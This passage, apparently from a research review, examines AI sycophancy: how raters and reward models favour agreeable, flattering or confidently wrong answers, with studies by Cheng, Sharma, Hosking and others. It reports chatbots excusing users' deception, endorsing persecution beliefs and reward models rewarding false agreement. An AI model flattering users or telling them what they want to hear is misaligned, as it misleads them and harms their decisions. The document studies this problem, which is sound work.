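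In Chatbot Arena, the largest gap in the table is for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement is least appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF often reward agreement in the doubtful categories. They summarize the signal as concentrated where agreement is appropriate, which fits HH-RLHF reasonably well but not the moral and interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena.

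Some of these figures could be noise. The researchers excluded categories with 100 or fewer comparisons but don't give the exact sizes of the ones they kept in this breakdown. In a category with just over 100 comparisons, half of them ties, chance alone could move the gap by about 13 points in either direction. That is too little to explain a gap of +23.4%, but the true gaps behind +3.4% and −2.3% could easily be zero. The +23.4% is also among the largest of many results, and such results tend to shrink when someone repeats the study.

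Annotators in the Community Alignment dataset don't consistently reject unwarranted agreement. Among its American annotators, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was +10.1% on invalid factual claims and only +3.4% on valid ones. The first figure is uncertain because it rests on about 125 choices. On contested claims about the users themselves, the same group clearly preferred the less agreeable answer (−14.2%).

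### Who was choosing

The three datasets differ in who rated the answers and why. Chatbot Arena's voters may be asking about their own quarrels, whereas the HH-RLHF crowdworkers were paid and worked under instructions. Community Alignment's annotators were recruited across countries for a study of how people's values differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these annotators may have judged the answers with those values in mind, while a Chatbot Arena voter picks a personal favourite.

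That would explain why the gap on invalid moral claims is so much larger in Chatbot Arena. A voter there may be asking about a real landlord and want to hear that revenge is fair, while a crowdworker who made up the landlord has less reason to care.

The grader's estimates of how open each user seemed to disagreement fit the same explanation. On contested claims in Chatbot Arena, the gap was +18.8% for users with low openness, who sounded defensive or seemed to want approval, and +6.0% for users who gave mixed signals. On invalid claims from users who invited criticism, voters leaned slightly the other way (−3.5%). Some people who ask for criticism may really want it, although a difference this small could be chance.

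HH-RLHF also had large gaps for users who seemed closed to disagreement, at +19.5% on contested claims and +19.3% on valid ones. Perhaps the crowdworkers judged the answers in character, or were attached to their own opinions.

The datasets differed more in high-stakes conversations. From low to high stakes, the gap rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF, and stayed near zero in Community Alignment. If this holds up, it should worry anyone who trains on public votes, because Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement more when bad advice could do more harm. A possible reason is that serious problems on Chatbot Arena are more often the voter's own.

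However, the datasets differ in more than the rater's role. Chatbot Arena has more invalid claims than HH-RLHF and the largest share of users who seem closed to disagreement. Community Alignment has more conversations about morals and about the users themselves. The two answers on Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may also come from the better model. Language doesn't seem to explain the contrast, since the gap in the English part of Community Alignment is only +0.7%. Researchers would have to give the same answers to raters under each set of rules to isolate the effect of role and instructions.

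### What a vote leaves out

In all these studies, researchers found the agreement by using a language model to detect it. The raters were instead asked to choose the better answer. GPT-4 may have flagged that one answer matched the user's beliefs, while the crowdworker noticed only that it was easier to read.

Sharma and colleagues' regression partly separates the effect of agreeing with the rater from the effects of rival features such as good writing, empathy and relevance. If agreement still predicts the choice after these adjustments, raters probably responded to something that goes with agreement, perhaps without being aware of it. For example, a person may prefer an answer that sounds sensible to them because it repeats what they already think.

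Lack of expertise is a poor explanation for the largest gap, +23.4% on moral and interpersonal claims, because a Chatbot Arena voter doesn't need special knowledge to see what is wrong with posting fake reviews of a landlord. But a voter who proposed such reviews may sincerely believe that the landlord deserves them, or may half know that the plan is wrong and welcome the support, and the vote would be the same in both cases.

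The HH-RLHF figure doesn't show which explanation is right either. Crowdworkers who invent a bad landlord don't believe he deserves fake reviews and don't need comforting about him, so both explanations predict a smaller gap than in Chatbot Arena.

Averages can also hide disagreement among raters. The result for unwarranted agreement in Community Alignment was almost exactly zero, which could mean that annotators didn't notice the fault or didn't care about it. It could also mean that half of them liked being agreed with and the other half disliked it.

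## Whether people notice the flattery they prefer

Votes show which answer people chose, but not what they thought of it. Researchers can learn more from experiments, in which they decide which answers flatter, assign them at random and then question the readers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) describes three such experiments on personal advice. Some of its authors also worked on the study of face and gentle wording in preference datasets.

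### How often chatbots take the user's side

Before the experiments, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 chatbots approve of what a user has done or plans to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The chatbots, listed in an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several small open models. The tests ran from March to August 2025, so newer chatbots may behave differently.

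The best-known result is that the chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is a gap in percentage points, although the paper doesn't say so. On the requests for advice, people affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the paper reports that the chatbots' rate was 48% higher. The paper's chart labels each chatbot with its difference from the 39%, and the technology news site The Decoder gives these differences as percentage points, ranging from 38 to 55. The average chatbot therefore affirmed the action about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people did. A relative increase of 48% would have meant a rate of about 58%.

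On the Reddit posts, the chatbots sided with the poster in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for people. A percentage increase can't be calculated from zero, so this gap can only be expressed in percentage points. The 49% figure in Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) covers the advice requests and the Reddit posts together, and is close to the average of the two gaps.

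The 0% arises because the researchers kept only posts where the verdict went against the poster. The 87% covers only answers that clearly affirmed the action or clearly didn't. For a typical chatbot, that was 885 of the 3,027 answers to the advice requests. The rest were neutral, or went along with the user without saying so. Cheng and colleagues counted the answers in several other ways and still found chatbots far more affirming than people.

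### Three experiments on quarrels

The experiments had 2,405 participants, all in the United States. In the first two, with 804 and 801 people, participants each read one of four disputes adapted from Reddit and imagined being the person who had posted it. Reddit users had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Some participants read GPT-4o's supportive reply. Others read a critical reply, for which the researchers had GPT-4o restate the Reddit users' arguments in its own style.

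The third experiment was closer to ordinary use. Each of 800 people recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues checked that the supportive version affirmed people about as often as ordinary commercial chatbots did when given the same conversations.

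Afterwards, participants rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to improve the situation, or changing something about themselves. Then they rated the AI. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after a supportive answer than after a critical one. Trust was rated from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

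| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

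People given supportive answers felt 62%, 43% and 25% more in the right across the three experiments, and were 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to make repairs. They rated the supportive answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, trust was 6% to 9% higher, and people said they were 13% more likely to return.

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. This is a useful check because writing an apology takes more commitment than answering a survey question about one.

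### What the higher ratings mean for training

Each person in these experiments saw only one kind of answer, whereas a rater chooses between two. The ratings still give a rough idea of how such a choice might go. If we picked one participant at random from each group in the live chat, the one with the supportive chatbot would give the higher quality rating about 59% of the time, ignoring ties and assuming the ratings follow a bell curve. The more agreeable answer won about as often in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

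The similarity is a little surprising, because the two chatbots in the experiment differed far more than two typical answers in a dataset. One approved of everything the participant had done, and the other condemned it. Many people must still have thought well of the critical one.

Such a stark comparison also makes the preference harder to interpret. In the live chats, the critical chatbot was instructed to disapprove whatever the story was, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants had probably behaved well, and even a fair-minded rater would mark down a chatbot that wrongly condemned them.

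Unfair criticism is a weaker explanation for the first two experiments, where the critical reply agreed with the Reddit users' verdict and the supportive reply still got higher ratings. A balanced reply would have been a better comparison than a condemning one, but when Cheng and colleagues tried to produce neutral replies, participants often read them as approval.

The first two experiments also don't fit the prediction that people who enjoy being supported will prefer support more strongly when the conflict is their own. People who only imagined excluding a relative or neglecting the housework liked support as much as people discussing their own lives. In the earlier version of the paper, which covers the imagined disputes with varied tone and the live chats, the quality rating was 9% higher for support in both experiments, and the likelihood of returning was 13% higher in both.

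This weakens the idea that vanity explains most of the preference, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. One used a single written reply and the other a conversation, and the participants with imagined disputes were told to answer as the person in the story. Perhaps people can take offence on behalf of a character. If so, a crowdworker who invents a user with a problem may also favour flattery.

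### Whether support looked like flattery

People may not have noticed the flattery when they gave these ratings. Stanford University's summary reports that participants called both kinds of AI objective "at the same rate" and infers that they couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable.

That inference has less support than it seems to. The figures, from an appendix to the earlier version, are counts of remarks, not ratings. Participants wrote a short reflection on the AI, and GPT-4o checked whether it mentioned objectivity or a lack of bias. It did in 7% of the reflections on supportive AI and 8% of those on critical AI, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Over 90% of people in each group didn't mention the subject, and some of them may have noticed the flattery but written about something else. Cheng and colleagues call the analysis limited and exploratory.

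Still, some people mistook support for a neutral opinion. Participants called the sycophantic AI "fair" and said it gave an "honest assessment", and one wrote of "helpful guidance free from bias".

In the second experiment, participants rated how objective the adviser seemed. Supportive answers had a larger effect on those who gave high ratings, making them feel more strongly that they were in the right and even less willing to repair the relationship. That fits the idea that flattery works best on people who don't recognise it. But being convinced may also have led participants to rate the adviser as more objective, since people tend to see arguments that have convinced them as objective.

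PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments in which people discussed political issues such as gun control with a chatbot that agreed or disagreed with them. They considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased. If people judge personal advice the same way, they would sometimes pick the flattering answer because they wanted an impartial one, which is worse than being unable to tell flattering and impartial advice apart.

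The wording of the answers helps explain this mistake. According to Stanford University, the chatbots rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to use academic-sounding language. One user asked whether he was wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The reply called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship apart from money. This gave the deception a respectable motive without obvious praise.

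Much of the flattery also consists of leaving things out. In the live chats, the supportive chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, while the critical one did so much more often. An omission is harder to notice than an undeserved compliment because the reader has to think of what is missing, such as a girlfriend's feelings, and that is difficult in the middle of a quarrel.

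These flaws still count as visible under the definition used here, because the user's own account contains what a reader needs to recognise them. But it goes too far to say that users themselves can plainly see them. When the advice is about their own conduct, the evidence leans towards users mistaking flattery for a fair assessment, though no one has measured how many do.

### Compliments are easier to spot than agreement

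The first experiment also varied the tone. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in a warm, casual style, like a close friend's, while keeping the content the same. The friendlier tone did not significantly change how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make repairs. Removing a chatbot's friendliness would therefore do little to stop it from persuading people that they had behaved well.

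Tone did affect one rating of the AI itself, trust in its morals. Support appears to have raised this trust by about 0.6 points when the tone was neutral and hardly at all when it was warm. The difference was only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence on its own.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people talk to one of four versions of a chatbot. It was either complimentary or neutral in manner, and it either adapted its position to the user's or kept its own. Adapting its position made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and lowered people's trust in it, but had the opposite effect for the neutral chatbot.

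Compliments seem to make people suspicious of a chatbot's agreement. A chatbot that praises users and then switches to their opinion looks insincere, whereas one that switches in a businesslike way seems persuaded by their argument. The public backlash against ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 shows that people can also notice the fault without help when it is blatant enough.

In the breakfast example, the compliments in answer A make the flattery easy to notice. Suppose a third answer had no compliments and gave a sober plan for loyalty cards, local advertising and a second van. It would be just as wrong, because the business loses $3 on every order. A rater who had learned to distrust gushing would probably be more likely to choose it.

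A developer can't assume that raters who mark down obvious praise will also mark down agreement. Those raters may instead teach the chatbot to agree more discreetly. Sun and Wang also warn that people could trust a chatbot more than its abilities justify if it sounds neutral while shifting its position.

A chatbot's flattery is easier to detect when it concerns facts than when it concerns personal matters. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) reports a small experiment in which 100 people did a task with a chatbot's help. For some of them, the chatbot went along with factually wrong beliefs. This group relied on the chatbot only 58% of the time and trusted it less by the end, while trust rose in the other group. People apparently don't like agreement once they can tell it is false. When they ask a chatbot about a quarrel, nothing comparable exposes false agreement, at least not before the conversation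 ends.

### Knowing that chatbots flatter

Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the *Science* paper, told Stanford University that users are "aware that models behave in sycophantic and flattering ways". He said his group was surprised that people don't realise the flattery makes them more self-centred and more dogmatic about morals.

People may know that chatbots flatter users and still believe that the answer on the screen is fair, so this general knowledge need not contradict the inference that users can't tell when a chatbot is being too agreeable. To apply that knowledge to their own conversation, they have to suspect that their case is weaker than they think, and the answer gives them reasons to think the opposite.

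Cheng and colleagues' second experiment comes close to testing whether general suspicion helps people resist flattery. They told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though an AI wrote all the replies and the wording was the same. People trusted the supposed AI less, particularly in moral matters, where they rated it 1.09 points lower on the 0-to-7 scale. Yet its support swayed them just as much as the supposed person's. Their preference for support also didn't depend significantly on how familiar they were with AI, or on any other trait the researchers measured.

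Distrust of AI doesn't help raters choose between a flattering answer and a frank one, because it lowers their ratings of both alike. They need a doubt that applies to only one of the answers.

Outsiders may be better at forming that doubt. Reddit users readily found fault with people whom the chatbots excused. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire built on the judgments of 877 people, who read conversations between a chatbot and a user and then rated the chatbot. Researchers were able to validate the questionnaire, which suggests that readers agree reasonably well about sycophancy when asked to judge the chatbot's behaviour.

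A contractor who rates a stranger's conversation is in a similar position, so contractors may notice more flattery than users do. But contractors usually have to say which answer is better, while the questionnaire directs attention to how the chatbot behaves towards the user.

### Enjoying one chatbot and learning from another

People may also realise that an agreeable chatbot has done little for them and like it anyway. Hall and Hart tested something close to this in a 2026 experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Lee (2026) summarises the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose AI that chimes in"), a post on a Korean blog that discloses its use of AI in writing.

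Lee reports that 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thoughts, one challenged them, and the third was a popular chatbot with no special instructions. People who used the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on enjoyment and how hard people thought.

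Hall and Hart didn't test whether anyone had actually learned more or made a better decision afterward. Lee also points out that the experiment covered a single conversation on one kind of topic, and that people might come to like a challenging chatbot over time. Even so, the people with the validating chatbot didn't think it had done everything well. They rated it lower for what they had learned than the other group rated the challenging one, but higher on almost everything that would make them return.

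This is the best evidence here that people can prefer a chatbot even when they are partly aware of its drawbacks. It falls short of proof, because each person used only one chatbot and could not know what the challenging one would have taught them. Recognising that you have learned little is also different from recognising that a chatbot has flattered you.

It does suggest that the wording of the question matters a good deal. A developer who asks users which conversation they enjoyed may get a chatbot that validates them, while asking the same users which conversation made them think might lead to something closer to the challenging chatbot. A thumbs-up button comes with neither question, so users decide for themselves what it means.

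### Thumbs up in real conversations

Anthropic has examined what people do with that button. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might leave people less in control of their own lives. They distinguished between conversations that could give someone false beliefs, those where the person left a moral judgment to Claude, and those where the person left it a personal decision, such as what to write to a partner. Flattery is one way Claude can reduce people's control, though it isn't the study's main subject. In some conversations, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED".

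Severe cases were rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. The researchers took user ratings from a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that people had marked with a thumbs up or down. For all three kinds of risk, interactions with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The researchers point out that this share should have been lower than average if people had found the risk both obvious and unpleasant.

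Some conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. Among these, the share of thumbs up was again above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. These users wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", and most kept those beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values or judgment. Some had sent a partner a message Claude had drafted, then wrote back that they regretted it instantly.

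This contrast fits the idea that people object to the fault when they notice it. People who hold a false belief don't realize it is false, so they see nothing to complain about. A message that has just ended a relationship is much harder to overlook. But the comparison is partly circular, because the signs of harm in the second group often included regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs down.

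The ratings have other weaknesses. People rated whole conversations, so a thumbs up may have been for something unrelated to the risky part. Nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same message. People who ask a chatbot to make a decision for them often want it to do so, and they can welcome a clear answer to "what should I say?" even if it doesn't flatter them.

Anthropic's thumbs ratings also don't translate directly into what training rewards. Anthropic tested a reward model it had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite this kind of answer. The model did not strongly favour such answers, but it did not discourage them either, which is better than one would expect from the thumbs ratings alone.

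### Pointing out the flattery before people choose

The researchers in these preference experiments never told people that an answer was flattering, or asked them to look for flattery, before they rated it. Cheng and colleagues came closest in their second experiment, but they labeled replies only as coming from a person or an AI. The experiments therefore lack the test that would best separate people who don't notice the flattery from people who want it.

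Cheng and colleagues expect that the right kind of label could work. In the earlier version of their paper, they suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. They propose disclaimers in the chat window and lessons that teach people to expect excessive agreement, but they haven't tried either.

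At the end of the live experiment, after participants had rated the chatbot, the researchers told all of them whether it had been set up to agree or disagree. Asking them to rate it again would have been an easy way to test how much of its appeal depended on people believing its opinion was real.

With an explicit label, the supportive chatbot would probably have lost some but not all of its appeal. Sun and Wang's participants withdrew their trust when flattery came with obvious compliments, so a label should also reduce trust. It may reduce enjoyment less, since Hall and Hart's participants enjoyed a chatbot from which they felt they had learned less. A label might therefore change the choice of a contractor who has to pick the more honest answer, but make little difference to a user who taps a heart at the end of a pleasant chat.

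## Whether confident answers are liked or mistaken for true

People who discussed a quarrel with a supportive chatbot sometimes mistook its support for a fair assessment. Raters could make a similar mistake about facts, choosing a false answer because they believe it.

### Corrections against convincing falsehoods

Sharma and colleagues tested this most directly in the experiment mentioned earlier, where crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected a misconception and one that endorsed it. Of the 266 misconceptions, about 75 came from a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, and about 50 came from a podcast that debunks claims about diet and health. GPT-4 suggested the rest, and one of the researchers checked them.

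The misconceptions fall into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest level includes the claims that climate change is a hoax and that sound can travel through a vacuum. The hardest includes the claims that all cells have a nucleus and that the sun looks yellow from space.

In each conversation, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One answer explained the mistake and the other endorsed it. For each endorsement, a model instructed to deceive people subtly made 4,096 attempts, and the researchers kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair of answers, which gave 1,330 choices. They saw only the user's message and the two answers, and had to choose the better one.

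The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but they did so less reliably on harder misconceptions. This fits missed errors much better than a liking for agreement. If raters chose endorsements because they like agreement, the difficulty of the claim should hardly matter, since an answer endorsing the claim that sound travels through a vacuum agrees with the user just as openly as one endorsing the claim that every cell has a nucleus. Difficulty does affect how many raters know that the claim is false.

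A liking for agreement could still play a smaller part. Raters who slightly prefer agreeable answers may still choose the correction if they know that red blood cells have no nucleus, but follow their preference if they are unsure. Showing raters the same two answers after a neutral question, such as "Do all cells have a nucleus?", would test this. If raters chose the false answer just as often, agreement with the user would have contributed nothing. Sharma and colleagues used only prompts in which the user held the misconception.

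The difficulty scale is also rough. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, so many of the levels differ by tiny amounts. Some of the hardest items are debatable, such as the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease. The researchers accept that a few may be true, so a rater who agreed with one of those may not have made a mistake. The endorsements also had an advantage because they were selected from thousands of attempts, and the researchers describe no comparable selection for the corrections. The results therefore apply more to unusually persuasive falsehoods than to the ones raters normally read.

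Most of the hard misconceptions also aren't visible flaws, because a rater who never studied biology can't tell just by reading an answer that some cells lack a nucleus. The experiment is therefore good evidence only about errors that raters need prior knowledge to spot.

### Why a bare correction loses

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on the same endorsements. That model had learned from both human choices and AI judgments. They compared each endorsement with the full correction and with a bare one such as "I don't think that's right." The reward model scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the full correction above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

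The 95% figure is weaker evidence of a taste for agreement than it looks, because the two answers differed in much more than agreement. The endorsement was a polished paragraph, while the bare correction left out what was true and why. The correction also sounded hesitant, since all three versions the researchers wrote say only that something "seems" wrong or that the speaker doesn't think it is right. A reward model could give such an answer a lower score for being short, unhelpful, blunt or unsure.

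Corrections usually won when they included an explanation. In the breakfast example, a bare "this won't work" might lose to the compliments in answer A, even among raters who had done the sum. An answer that shows the loss and suggests a higher price would have a better chance. But if a chatbot can offer only "I don't think that's right", training on these scores would teach it to agree.

The crowdworkers saw only the full corrections, so it is unclear whether people would be as harsh on bare ones. The 45% is closer to something the researchers measured in people, who also made more mistakes on harder claims.

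Newer reward models have the same problem, at least with short factual questions. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on multiple-choice questions, using only those where each model had given the right answer the highest score. When a wrong suggestion from the user was added, the models favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time, and ignorance of the right answer can't be the reason.

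### Assertive answers and the errors people miss

A rater who chooses a confident wrong answer may like the tone or may believe the claim. In the study of crowdworkers' error marks described earlier, Hosking and colleagues had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative and persuasive, or cautious and uncertain, as if they didn't know the topic. Other instructions called for simple words suited to a child, or for long words and technical terms.

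The instructions for marking errors told the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers marked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows how many answers each group marked as containing a factual error, and how many as misstating something in the user's request, such as a detail in the article to summarise. It leaves out refusals.

| Style of answer | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Misstates the request, crowdworkers | Misstates the request, researchers |
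|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. In the assertive answers, the crowdworkers reported factual errors less than a tenth as often as the researchers did. Complex language had no clear effect on how often the crowdworkers reported factual errors (4.4%, compared with 5.1% for simple language).

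The researchers marked only about 60 answers in each style, so some of the differences they found between styles could be chance. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. But the crowdworkers' figures come from about 300 answers per style, and they show the opposite pattern to the researchers' figures.

The last two columns matter most for visible flaws, because a reader can catch these errors using only the text on the screen. For example, an article might say that a company lost money while the summary says it made a profit. The crowdworkers still missed most of these errors in assertive answers, even though checking for them was part of their job. A rater who is just choosing the better answer has even less reason to check.

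Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, describe psychological research showing that people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to process. They also describe the halo effect, in which an overall impression of something affects judgments of its separate qualities, so an answer that seems good because it is fluent also seems accurate.

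Hosking and colleagues found signs of a reverse halo effect. They sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the same model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these answers, even though the facts were no worse, apparently because the answers fit the request so poorly.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that raters who find the content hard to judge, or who lack the energy to try, may assume that a longer answer is better. It also suggests that they may simply like longer answers. Raters might likewise assume that an assertive answer is better, or simply like the tone.

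### Whether people also like the assertive tone

Other crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues rated how assertive each answer was, and still others rated its overall quality. The correlation between assertiveness and quality ratings was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between complexity and quality ratings was 0.53.

These correlations can't show that people like assertiveness, because the hidden instructions changed what the answers said as well as how they said it. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, a model given cautious instructions replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin but could explain regular gin. Almost anyone would rate that below a recipe. Cautious instructions also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. So people probably seemed to like assertive answers partly because those answers more often did what the user asked.

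Another result from the same study supports the explanation that raters miss errors in confident answers. The people who marked errors also gave each answer an overall rating, and their ratings matched the errors more closely than those of people who had never seen the list of error types. Looking for errors seems to make people give them more weight. Some people may have lowered their rating only to be consistent with a factual error they had just marked. Even so, people who were content with false but confident answers would have had little reason to mark them down.

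Hosking and colleagues also looked at whether training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Among answers of equal rated quality, those from Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, were more assertive than those from the other models. Command 52B, which its developer had fine-tuned on preference scores without the same kind of reinforcement learning, was the least assertive for its quality. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways.

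### Hedges in preference data

Researchers can study tone in real preference data by counting phrases such as "I think" and "I'm not sure". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted these hedges, and strengtheners such as "I'm certain", in four datasets, one of them synthetic, that had been used to train a public reward model.

Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners, which express certainty, were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. When the researchers compared the texts in pairs, plain answers won somewhat more often than answers with hedges or strengtheners. Raters therefore had a small preference for answers without hedges, but they didn't favour explicit expressions of certainty.

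People read a plain answer as confident even without words that stress certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions about obscure capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's answer. People chose to rely on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the answer began with words expressing certainty, and about as often when it began with a plain phrase like "the answer is". When it began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

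Participants used the AI's tone to judge whether its answers were right, and did so well when the tone was reliable. In a later version of the game, the AI was confident when it was right and hedged when it was wrong, and participants soon relied on the confident answers 99% of the time and the hedged ones about 1%. In another version, the AI was sometimes confident and wrong, and participants accepted those false answers 73% of the time. They lost a point for accepting a false answer, so they presumably believed the ones they accepted.

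A rater who marks down hedged answers may therefore be making a reasonable guess about which answer is true. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that hedged answers from recent models were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so a rater with no other clue would do well to choose the unhedged answer.

But the clue is weak, because 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Training on these choices could weaken it further by discouraging hedges on both right and wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues saw a change in that direction in older GPT and Llama 2 models. When asked to express their certainty, the base models used more hedges than strengtheners, while the versions trained with human feedback used more strengtheners.

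Hedges can also help people notice errors they would otherwise accept. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people worked alongside an AI. When the AI hedged on every turn where it was wrong and on no others, acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%. In another condition, the AI decided when to hedge and sometimes hedged when it was right. Acceptance of those correct turns fell from 87% to 49%, though no differences in this condition were statistically significant. People seem to have treated a hedge as a warning about the content, whether or not the content was wrong.

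### The same answer with and without a hedge

None of this separates people who like a confident tone from people who use it to guess what is true. Telling them apart requires answers that differ in only one respect at a time. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Vanuatu, which is Port Vila. A plain wrong answer would be "The capital is Luganville," and a hedged wrong answer would be "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the capital is Luganville." The plain and hedged right answers would have the same wording but name Port Vila.

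Most raters don't know the capital of Vanuatu, so the experimenter should run each comparison twice, giving half of the raters the correct answer beforehand.

| Answers compared | Rater doesn't know the capital | Rater knows the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wrong and plain right | Choosing Luganville is a missed error | Choosing Luganville is carelessness |
| Plain right and hedged right | Choosing the plain answer could be a liking for confidence or trust in it | Choosing the plain answer is sensible |
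| Plain wrong and hedged wrong | Choosing the plain answer could be a liking for confidence or trust in it | Choosing the plain answer suggests a liking for confidence |
| Plain wrong and hedged right | Choosing Luganville could be a missed error or a liking for confidence | Choosing Luganville suggests a liking for confidence that outweighs the truth |

For raters who know the capital, the most revealing comparison is between two wrong answers, one hedged and one stated plainly. A rater who cares about the user should prefer the hedged answer, because it at least gives the user a reason to check. If raters who know the capital choose the plain answer anyway, it can't be because they missed the error.

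Comparing two correct answers is much less informative. If the chatbot is right, an unnecessary hedge only makes the user check something true. Preferring the answer without the hedge is good judgment, so a study that found this preference would not be evidence of a flaw in the raters.

The most important comparison for training is between the plain wrong answer and the hedged right one, because preferring confidence there rewards a false answer. Suppose 60% of uninformed raters choose Port Vila when both answers are plain, but only 40% do when Port Vila is hedged. If 95% of informed raters choose the hedged Port Vila, the uninformed ones were mostly using tone to guess which answer was right. If a third of informed raters still choose Luganville, and few of them do when both answers are plain, then many care more about tone than facts.

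A careful experimenter would also control for length, since a rater may choose "The capital is Luganville" because it is shorter. A version that begins "I'm completely sure that" would be about as long as the hedged one. Zhou and colleagues found that raters in their datasets slightly preferred plain answers to emphatic ones, which suggests that this control matters.

### What reward models do with these comparisons

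Researchers have run most of these comparisons on reward models, which are cheaper to test than people. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to answers from a standard test set. When the answers were otherwise identical, reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher. This held for both the better answers in the test set and the worse ones, for which a low confidence score would have been more justified.

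Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally lack answers with confidence scores, so the reward models must have extended something they learned from ordinary answers. Few if any raters had chosen between "Confidence: 9" and "Confidence: 2", so this result is weak evidence of how people would choose.

Fein and colleagues ran newer tests that nearly match the Vanuatu example. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of right and wrong answers and compared the scores with those of the plain versions. This table shows the results for MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. A good reward model would be above 50% in every column.

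| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong | Hedged right beats plain wrong | Plain right beats hedged right, on questions it ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 46.3% | 99.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 55.6% | 99.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 30.9% | 99.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 56.8% | 95.8% |
| DeBERTa | 37.6% | 46.0% | 64.1% |

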